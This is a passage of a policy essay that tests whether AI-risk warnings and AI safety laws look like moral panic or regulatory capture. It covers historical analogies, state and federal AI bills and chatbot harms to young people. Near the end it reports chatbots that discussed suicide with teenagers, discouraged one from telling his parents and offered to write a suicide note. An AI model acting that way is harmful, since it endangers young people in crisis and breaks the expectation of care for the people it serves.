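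The third explanation is that warnings about future harms distract from present ones. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), of the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In 1953, cigarette executives decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead draw attention to enormous future harms, which makes discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. He finds no mention of societal collapse in a 2016 US government document on AI risks or a 2021 European Commission one. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and then praised the companies' voluntary rules. Some months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

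This sequence is suggestive, but the companies' warnings may not have caused the weakening. European governments also worried about falling behind in AI, and the Act as adopted kept its rules on hiring software and added duties for makers of the most powerful models. Kayser-Bril compares AI companies with nuclear companies, which he notes always played down the chance of catastrophe. They presumably did so because frightening the public was bad for business, so the comparison also makes the AI companies' behaviour harder to explain as a simple commercial calculation.

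Capture and distraction also imply opposite aims. Sacks thinks the companies warn to obtain regulation, while Kayser-Bril thinks they warn to escape it. A company could want both, by welcoming rules about distant dangers, which would keep out rivals, while resisting rules about present harms that raise its own costs. Anyone who argues this has to say which laws each company supported and opposed, because otherwise any position a company takes will seem to confirm the argument.

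### The record producers who wanted a panic

Moral panic theory has more room for self-interested alarm than Cohen's first account suggests. McRobbie and Thornton (1995), in *Rethinking 'Moral Panic' for Multi-Mediated Social Worlds*, describe how parts of the British music business courted a panic over acid house, a style of dance music linked with the drug ecstasy. In 1988, on the sleeve of the album that launched the style, London Records predicted that the music would be among the most controversial sounds of the year and would outrage people who objected to glamorising drugs.

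Music magazines then ran stories about ecstasy in clubs for months and wondered why the tabloids had not noticed. In August *Time Out* imagined the tabloid headlines. The tabloids put the story on their front pages in September, while the government, the opposition and the police tried to ignore it for as long as they could. One music monthly called such panics a "priceless PR campaign", and McRobbie and Thornton explain that instrumental dance music by little-known performers had few other ways to attract attention.

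The case shows that companies can profit from alarm about their own products, so sceptics who attribute this motive to AI companies have a precedent. But teenagers bought the records partly because their elders disapproved, while AI companies' customers include banks and hospitals, which have little reason to find disapproval attractive. Some AI companies have also asked for government oversight, which London Records did not do.

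### Testing the motives

Outsiders cannot observe motives directly, but they can ask when a warning began, who else gives it, whom the proposed rules would restrict, and what the speaker has given up.

| Warning | Did it come before the financial interest? | Do the speakers lack a financial stake? | Would it restrict the speakers? | Has it cost them anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | For some signatories | Some do, mainly academics | It proposed no rules | Little |
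| Hinton's departure, 2023 | No | Largely, after he left | He no longer worked for a developer | His post at Google |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Unknown for most | No | Yes, if governments used the tools | Little so far |
| Amodei's proposals, 2026 | His concern did, but not his call to slow down | No | Mostly | Some delay and political goodwill |

I. J. Good wrote about the basic worry in 1965, long before the companies existed. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Amodei dates his own work on AI risk to 2016, about five years before he helped to found Anthropic. The paper he co-wrote that year was about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because going around it would take longer. It is good evidence that he was already interested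 in safety, but not that he already believed in the catastrophes he describes today.

Amodei's call for a slowdown is much more recent. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Anthropic was ahead by the time he changed his mind, but the summer of 2026 had also brought faster progress and the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The timing is therefore consistent with either self-interest or a response to those events.

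People with little to gain give similar warnings. Hinton no longer works for an AI company, Bengio is an academic, and many of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought extinction was a serious possibility. The campaigners who publicly called Anthropic unsafe are not trying to sell its products. This agreement makes it unlikely that companies invented the danger to sell models or win favourable laws. It does not support the companies' preferred remedies in the same way, because Hinton can be right about the danger even if Amodei's plan for dealing with it favours Anthropic.

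Many of the employees who signed the July letter hold shares in their companies. A slowdown could reduce the value of those shares, or protect it by preserving a company's lead. Coxon gave up shares when he left, so his warning is stronger evidence of sincerity than a signature from someone who stayed.

A more demanding test is whether a proposed rule would restrict its proposer, and Anthropic's record on this is uneven. When its draft bill leaked in October, some of the harshest criticism came from people who share the company's fears. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a rival bill in Congress and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. He� thought it read like business interests winning out over safety. The company promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc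 (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's earlier policy proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. He said ideas from the September essay were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for. He is right on this point, since a text that lobbyists hand to Congress is usually better evidence of what a company will accept than an essay by its chief executive.

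Amodei went further in the November essay. He wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases, and companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also wrote that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company seeking only to keep out rivals would have little reason to invite lawsuits against itself.

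Sacks's point about fixed costs still holds, because a rule that restricts Anthropic can hurt a start-up more. Legislators could address much of this objection by exempting small developers. But VandeHei and Allen note that small models also carry risks, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

Karpf raises a further problem about the evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company. If the companies pay them well, they will depend on the companies, but if they earn a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, they will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He adds that supervisors work in banks only because governments require them. Amodei has since moved towards Karpf's position on this. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI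 rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned in November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. A legal requirement would stop a company from removing its evaluators, but it would not determine who pays them.

### What the companies have given up

On the night Amodei published his September essay, Sacks dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

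Altman's decision to postpone a very large share sale disappointed those who had hoped for it, Berkowitz reports, so it involved a sacrifice. But the delay does not slow the development of any model, and OpenAI may also have had business reasons to wait.

Anthropic went ahead with its own plans for a listing, which Karpf takes as a measure of how worried Amodei really is. According to VandeHei and Allen, however, the company has pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Delays put a company at a disadvantage when competitors are selling new models, and a company that used danger only as an advertisement would have little reason to accept them. But Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is a small part of that.

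Warning about AI has also hurt its developers politically. By October, AI leaders were becoming a "monumental political liability", according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. If the warnings were a plan to win favourable rules, the plan was going badly. Eleven weeks after the September essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but Congress had passed no new law.

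The AI race continued even as developers warned about it. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes OpenAI writing in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". Yet VandeHei and Allen found models growing more powerful by the day. They also report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Kayser-Bril similarly complains that in 2023 none of the executives who had called for a moratorium on new models observed it.

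AI companies that sincerely fear their technology might still race to build it. Their position resembles the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff, and its rivals build the dangerous system anyway. A frightened company could therefore keep racing while asking the government to stop everyone at once. Since a company that only wanted to win would race too, racing by itself is little evidence of whether a company's warnings are sincere.

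The dilemma excuses less than the companies sometimes suggest. Anthropic is a leader in the race, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but he argues that a leader can also pull others towards safer practices. Mowshowitz, who fears AI as much as Amodei does, replies that this trade-off is not a good one if the leader's own practices are inadequate. A company can also choose how hard to lobby for a binding rule, and the dilemma does not excuse circulating a weak one.

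Overall, the evidence favours Karpf's view over the idea that the warnings are a hoax. The leading executives probably believe that AI is dangerous, and commercial interest affects what they propose to do about it and how much they will give up. Threat inflation only partly describes this, because a speaker can overstate how much a remedy would help without overstating the threat.

### Szilard and Asilomar

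Other scientists have warned about work they were doing themselves. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented it, and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In early 1939 he urged colleagues in America and France not to publish results that could help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and that was enough to defeat the attempt at secrecy. AI companies say a slowdown would fail in the same way if only some of them took part.

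Szilard then did what Amodei says he is doing. He helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and joined the American project to build one before Germany could. In July 1945, with Germany defeated, he organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had been given a chance to accept them. About 70 scientists signed it, and the United States dropped two bombs the following month.

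His case shows that a person can sincerely fear a technology, help to build it, and hold a patent on it. He was right that a bomb was possible but overestimated how close Germany was to building one. The German programme never came near to producing a bomb, and by the time the Allies knew this, their own was almost finished. Amodei likewise argues that democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Fear of a rival deserves as much checking as fear of the technology, because people who fear a technology give the rival as their reason for continuing to build it.

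The biologists who discovered how to join DNA from different species chose to pause some of their work. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria, and researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines the next year and relaxed them as experience showed that the experiments were safer than many had feared.

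Berg and his colleagues do better than the AI companies on most of the tests of motive. Their warning came before the biotechnology industry. Herbert Boyer, one of the signatories, did not co-found Genentech until 1976. The rule they proposed applied first to their own laboratories, and they obeyed it for seven months before anyone required them to. Critics still complained that the scientists had kept control of the subject by treating it as a technical question of safety and leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering genes, which resembles Karpf's complaint about Amodei. The biologists were sincere, but most of the dangers they feared did not appear, so passing every test of motive does not make a warning correct.

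Asilomar is also an easier case than AI. The researchers mostly worked in universities, where a delay meant losing priority and prestige but not billions of dollars. Many relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health, which could withdraw them from anyone who broke its guidelines. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who have no comparable guidelines to enforce.

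## Whether AI safety laws look like panic-driven lawmaking

Legislators cannot restrain AI companies by threatening to withdraw their grants, as the National Institutes of Health could with biologists, so they have to pass laws. Critics often treat those laws as products of panic. In 2023, ITIF counted Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the late amendments to the European Union's AI Act among the signs of a panic. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) writes that "We marvel, then we fear, then we regulate," a pattern he traces back to the printing press.

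Dickinson notes that members of Congress proposed more than 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024. But any member can propose a bill, so the number is weak evidence of how carefully legislators make law. The history of the measures that got furthest is better evidence.

### Signs of a law made in a panic

Criminal justice researchers use the term "crime control theater" for laws that calm the public without solving the problem. Timothy Griffin and Monica Miller defined it in 2008 as responses that "generate the appearance, but not the fact, of crime control". Their main example was AMBER Alert, the American system that broadcasts descriptions of abducted children and their abductors. Officials created it after a stranger murdered nine-year-old Amber Hagerman in Texas in 1996.

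Jessup and Miller (2015), in *Fear, Hype, and Stereotypes*, explain why the alerts seldom save children in cases like hers. Of children murdered by unknown abductors, 74% die within three hours, but in most such cases nobody reports the child missing for at least two hours. In a sample of 280 alerts, just over half went out one to six hours late. Many of the advertised successes involve a parent who kept a child after a visit, which is not the danger the system was built for.

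Jessup and Miller list four criteria for crime control theater: a reaction to a moral panic, unquestioned acceptance, an appeal to myths about villains and innocent victims, and failure in practice. These criteria need some changes before anyone can apply them to AI laws, because the first assumes a panic occurred and the last requires years of results. The label is also too easy to apply broadly. Jessup and Miller count the Patriot Act as a failure partly because it produced no real evidence of terrorist cells in the United States, but a successful law might also leave no cells to find.

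A more useful checklist relies on things that observers can see when a law passes:

- One shocking event, or a cluster of similar ones, prompts the law.
- Legislators pass it within weeks.
- Hardly anyone votes against it.
- Legislators hear little evidence.
- The remedy does not address how the harm arises.
- The penalties are harsh.
- The law requires no later review.

The last sign matters because, as *Understanding Crime Control Theater* points out, such policies can outlive the public feeling that produced them.

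These signs show how legislators acted but don't measure how great the danger was. In July 1962 Americans learned how narrowly they had avoided the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. By October, Congress had passed a law requiring manufacturers to prove their drugs worked, with no votes against it in either house. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had earlier investigated comic books, had held hearings on the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was stalled until the scandal. The law followed a shocking event and passed quickly and unanimously, and it addressed a real danger.

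### The Dangerous Dogs Act

Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is a standard example of a panicked law. In May 1991, pit bull terriers badly injured a man, a two-year-old and a six-year-old girl, Rucksana Khan, within eleven days. Four days after the attack on Rucksana, the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, announced a ban on breeding and owning dogs bred for fighting (Hansard, 1991). The House of Commons passed the bill in one day in June, and it became law in July.

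The opposition promised its support and complained mainly that Baker was doing too little. Its spokesman, Roy Hattersley, said the government had voted down similar proposals a year earlier. The attacks had evidently changed what ministers would accept, but they also had some evidence to act on. They had consulted the public on dog control in 1990, and according to Hansard, Baker told the Commons that animal welfare groups and vets wanted fighting dogs gone.

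Another MP, Robert Maclennan, made the best argument against the remedy. Pit bulls were responsible for only 111 of the 465 serious dog attacks in London in the previous year, so a ban would leave most of the problem untouched. But the figure also supports Baker's case, because pit bulls probably made up far less than a quarter of London's dogs.

Under the UK's Dangerous Dogs Act, an owner could go to prison for six months for keeping a banned dog without an exemption. Until 1997, courts also had to order the dog's destruction. Owners had to prove that their dog was not a pit bull, a type that even experts found hard to define. *The UK Dangerous Dogs Act* (Allcock and Campbell, 2021) cites a study at a Scottish emergency department that found no fall in bites after the Act. Alsatians and mongrels were the dogs most often involved.

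A hurried law can contain both a poor remedy and a reasonable one. The Act also made it an offence to let any dog get dangerously out of control in public. Allcock and Campbell want Parliament to abolish the breed ban, but they found that this offence seemed to protect people in most of the cases they studied.

The Act did not require a review. In 2018, a committee of MPs found insufficient evidence for the government's claim that the breed ban was essential to public safety (UK Parliament, *Changing the dog breed ban is desirable, achievable*, 2018). The government kept the ban anyway, and in 2023 it added another type, the XL Bully.

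Some lawyers think the Act's reputation is unfair. *Muzzling the menace* (LCCSA, 2012), from a London solicitors' association, calls the usual story of a knee-jerk law "a caricature" of a genuine response to public concern. *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies*, a comparison of European countries, finds that a single dog bite can leave politicians with a "forced choice", and that the outcome then depends on each country's institutions. Ministers may hurry because doing nothing has become politically impossible, even if they are not frightened themselves.

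### Seven AI measures

The table gives the history of seven AI measures, but only five are new laws. Italy's ban was an order under an existing privacy law, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047.

| Measure | Dates | Votes | Evidence and amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT ban | Data breach on 20 March 2023, ban on 30 March | The regulator's president acted alone; its panel ratified the order on 8 April | No hearing beforehand; talks with OpenAI on 5 April; new conditions on 11 April |
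| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Act proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 | European Parliament 523–46, with 49 abstentions | Long negotiations; governments disputed these rules until December 2023 |
| California SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024, vetoed September 2024 | Senate 32–1, Assembly 48–16, Senate again 30–9 | Committee hearings in both houses; major amendments in August |
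| California SB 53 | Introduced January 2025, signed September 2025 | Large majorities in both houses | Drew on an expert report that the governor requested after the veto |
| New York RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025, signed December 2025 | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | The governor negotiated a substantial rewrite after the vote |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar bill in February 2026; SB 315 signed July 2026 | Senate 52–5, House 110–0 | Hearings in April and May; four Senate floor amendments |
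| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Introduced January 2025, signed October 2025 | Senate 33–3, Assembly 59–1 | Committee hearings; amendments narrowed its duties |

The next table compares each measure against the checklist, with the Dangerous Dogs Act included for comparison. "Yes" means the measure shows that sign of panic.

| Sign | Dogs Act | Italy | EU | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE | SB 315 | SB 243 |
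|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking event | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Fast passage | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Near-unanimity | Yes | Not applicable | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Little evidence | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Poorly aimed remedy | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
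| Harsh penalties | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| No later review | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

None of the AI measures resembles a panic-driven law as closely as the Dogs Act does. Several of the scores depend on judgement, especially those for the remedy, where critics have their strongest case.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban was the hastiest of the seven. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. He used an emergency power that let him act before the rest of the panel met.

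The Garante soon agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI explained how it used people's data and gave them ways to object and to have false information about them corrected or erased (*Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). OpenAI complied, and the service returned at the end of April. Most of the conditions directly addressed the Garante's complaints. The weakest was an age check that relied on users to state their own age, though the Garante also demanded a plan for a better one.

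Later events partly support the critics. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that Ireland's regulator had taken over responsibility for OpenAI before the Garante reached its decision. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. In May 2026, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start. The Italian order was hasty, but it probably responded to a real problem.

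ITIF was also wrong to treat the ban as part of a general alarm about powerful AI. The Garante's order concerned privacy and children's access, and the same legal complaints would have applied to a much less capable chatbot that handled data the same way.

### The late rules in the EU AI Act

The best evidence for ITIF's view is the timing of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no special duties for these models. The European Parliament added demanding ones in the first half of 2023, when alarm about ChatGPT was high.

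However, the idea of regulating general-purpose AI predates the alarm. The EU's member states had already drafted rules for it when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and ministers adopted their text six days later. France, Germany and Italy later tried to replace binding rules for the most general models with codes of conduct. Negotiators settled the dispute only in December 2023, after three days of talks.

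Those last talks produced the rule that a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Critics can reasonably call this crude, because computing power is an imperfect guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less of it. The Act allows the Commission to change the threshold, so legislators foresaw the problem. They also set fines for these developers at up to 3% of worldwide turnover, a heavy penalty but a familiar one in European law.

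### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test them for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down. It would also have let the state sue developers whose carelessness led to disaster. Nancy Pelosi, the former US House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and many AI researchers and investors thought its requirements were too vague to follow.

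The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, replied that it asked companies to do the safety testing they had already promised. In August 2024 he accepted major changes, dropping a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for false statements. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and asked for rules based on better evidence.

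Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, for a report on frontier AI, and Wiener drew on it for SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It does not make them liable for disasters, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. State officials must recommend updates to its definitions every year. California's legislature waited for the report and then responded to the veto with a milder bill, unlike the House of Commons in 1991.

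New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter law. The version that passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Critics had some reason to call the risk standard vague, since developers and regulators had no agreed way to tell when a risk became unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a milder version that removed the prohibition, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and was close to California's law. Most of this bargaining happened in private, which is a fair complaint about the process.

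### A unanimous vote in Illinois

SB 315 looks more like panic legislation at first. It began in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) records that senators replaced its entire text with an AI bill. They passed the new version on 21 May 2026, and the House approved it six days later with no votes against.

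But the text was not new to legislators. A bill with the same name and similar duties had been public since 3 February, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB3312* (2026), and both bills drew on laws in California and New York. A Senate committee had heard from OpenAI in April. *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (Schweikert, 2026) also reports that later amendments addressed concerns from Republicans, Anthropic, a safety group and the state's emergency agency.

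The main dispute was over a new requirement for yearly audits by independent firms. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that a working group of legislators had looked into whether suitable auditors existed, and that both small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. He addressed who would do the audits better than he addressed what standards they would apply. Legislators left time to develop standards, since the audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

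The sponsors used some alarming language. At the signing, Didech said the harms were not theoretical and mentioned an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a water utility (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). A yearly audit of a developer's safety plan might not have prevented either. Didech also compared the law to the safeguards governments introduced for cars, electricity and air travel without banning them.

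Scott Wisor of Secure AI, the safety group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that auditors check whether a company follows its own safety plan, so a company could follow a poor plan, pass the audit and release a dangerous model. The laws in California and New York also rely heavily on plans that companies write themselves. If these laws are theatre, it is because they may reassure the public while controlling too little, whereas opponents of AI regulation usually fear that it will control too much.

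Both OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to create a common standard. This support makes the unanimous vote poor evidence of a panic like the one over the Mods and Rockers, who did not help to draft the laws against them.

It does partly support another of Dickinson's arguments, that large technology companies end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them. He would rely instead on older, general law, which lets people sue over harm and prosecutors charge criminals. That law already covers many AI harms, but courts usually act after somebody has been hurt. A published safety plan could help a court decide whether a developer had been careless, so the two approaches can work together.

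### Chatbots and children

California's SB 243 had the clearest emotional trigger of the new AI laws, because parents blamed chatbots for the deaths of their children. It passed almost unanimously, but legislators spent more than seven months on it, and its remedies are closely related to the harm. Companies must tell users that they are talking to a machine when this might not be obvious, and remind children to take a break at least every three hours. They must also have a procedure for handling conversations about suicide.

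Some child-safety groups withdrew their support because amendments had made the bill too weak. Newsom signed the bill and, on the same day, vetoed AB 1064, a stricter one, saying it might unintentionally stop children from using such products at all. If panic had controlled the outcome, the stricter bill should have been more likely to become law.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The federal government acted much faster than any state legislature. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give officials access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell or send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.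 Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

A small number of officials acted against one company on national security grounds, which is closer to the setting in which scholars study threat inflation. The episode was not a moral panic, because the public had not demanded the withdrawal and few Americans named AI as the country's main problem that summer.

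It is harder to judge whether the officials inflated the threat. Kaufmann could compare the Bush administration's claims about Iraq with what its own analysts had written, but there is no comparable public record here. As of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Secrecy makes exaggeration easier, but does not prove that anyone exaggerated. Anthropic's own announcement about Mythos in April shows that officials did not invent the danger. The models' return after 19 days could mean Anthropic had fixed a problem or officials had overreacted.

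Securitisation is a safer description, because it doesn't require judging the size of the threat. Officials treated commercial software as a security emergency and used an unusual power to control it, without a vote or a public hearing. By the checklist's standards, this was hastier than any of the state laws.

### Federal bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

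| Proposal | Sponsor | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Places government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways |

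The SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Critics could fairly call this power vague unless the final text explains how officials would measure that growth. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long delay for a law written in a panic.

The Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence looks more like panic legislation, because its sponsors introduced it in the same month as Coxon's warning and its penalties are harsh. However, a proposal by two members of Congress doesn't show what Congress will accept.

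Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, and the law firm WilmerHale expects it to hold hearings on AI and issue subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). If members hear evidence at these hearings before they vote, the resulting law will have little in common with the Dangerous Dogs Act. A serious AI accident could still lead them to vote within weeks.

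## Which framing fits which AI fear

Members of the new Congress will hear about several AI fears at once, and the evidence for them is uneven. Some parents have lost children who had confided in a chatbot for months, but there is hardly any evidence that terrorists have used AI to mount an attack they could not have mounted without it.

### Chatbots and young people

Campaigners for children raised this alarm, much as in Orben's cycle. Torney (2025), of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that chatbots posed "unacceptable risks" to children and teenagers. The newsletter After Babel compared AI companions (chatbots built for emotional attachment) with social media. It called for legislators to act while companions were new, because social media had become hard to remove from children's lives.

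*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the deaths that prompted the alarm. In 2024 a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations in which a chatbot discussed suicide with him and did not encourage him to speak to his family or a professional. In 2025 a 16-year-old died by suicide after a chatbot discouraged him from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write a note for him.

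The courts have not decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reviewed court records up to late October and found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The 14-year-old's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the maker of Character.AI, and in May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for the claims about design defects and declined, at that stage, to treat its output as protected speech. The parties settled before the court tested the evidence.

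Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of minors. It had also struggled significantly with revenue (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Two days later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

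Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for mental health support vary widely. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those who had, 91.7% found the advice at least somewhat helpful and 63.3% had told nobody about it. In *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents*, Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues (2026) found that only 2.7% of pupils in England had used AI for mental health support in the past year.

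The English survey took place earlier in 2025 and included younger pupils, but the difference in wording probably matters too. The English survey listed AI among sources of support such as health services, whereas the American one asked about advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of definitions directly. Of 620,699 ChatGPT conversations, 0.21% concerned mental health when the definition required the user to be seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90% did when it included any mention of the subject. A company could accurately quote the lower figure, and a campaigner the higher one.

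Heavy users of AI are more often depressed, but this may be because depressed people turn to chatbots more, not because AI made them depressed. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, daily users had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, describe a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health. One study cannot settle the question, but the English findings are consistent with it, since pupils who were lonely or had harmed themselves were more likely to use AI for support.

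There is better evidence that chatbots handle a crisis badly. Zuromski and colleagues cite a test in which researchers posed as a self-harming 13-year-old and a chatbot gave harmful replies 44% of the time. Newer models respond much better to direct statements about suicide but still miss hints spread over several messages, which is how teenagers often disclose such thoughts. Companion chatbots do worse than general ones. These findings come from simulations, however, and Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the counselling service Crisis Text Line, found no study that had followed young users to see whether chatbots raised or lowered their risk of suicide.

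Campaigners have faced the same lack of conclusive research before. According to Orben, during the panic about television, a 1989 editorial in *Pediatrics* urged professionals not to minimise television's effect on children just because the research was inconclusive. Chatbots differ from television in that they can reply to a child who mentions suicide, and investigators can read the reply.

The change in ITIF's position reflects how much the evidence has changed. In 2023 it advised legislators against laws aimed at generative AI until the panic had passed. ITIF's report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) still warns against "moral panic about chatbots", but also says that child suicides and violence "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations". It recommends rules on conversations about suicide and an opt-in signal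 on children's devices, and opposes bans for minors and age checks for all users.

This fear has the form of a classic technopanic, but it contains a real problem. The claim that chatbots have failed some suicidal children is well founded, but the claim that they are damaging a generation is still a guess and resembles the old fears about radio. Magid (2024), in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, warned that exaggerating a risk for everyone can make it harder to protect the most vulnerable. Research so far supports this warning, since the danger seems greatest for young people already in distress.

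### Deepfakes and elections

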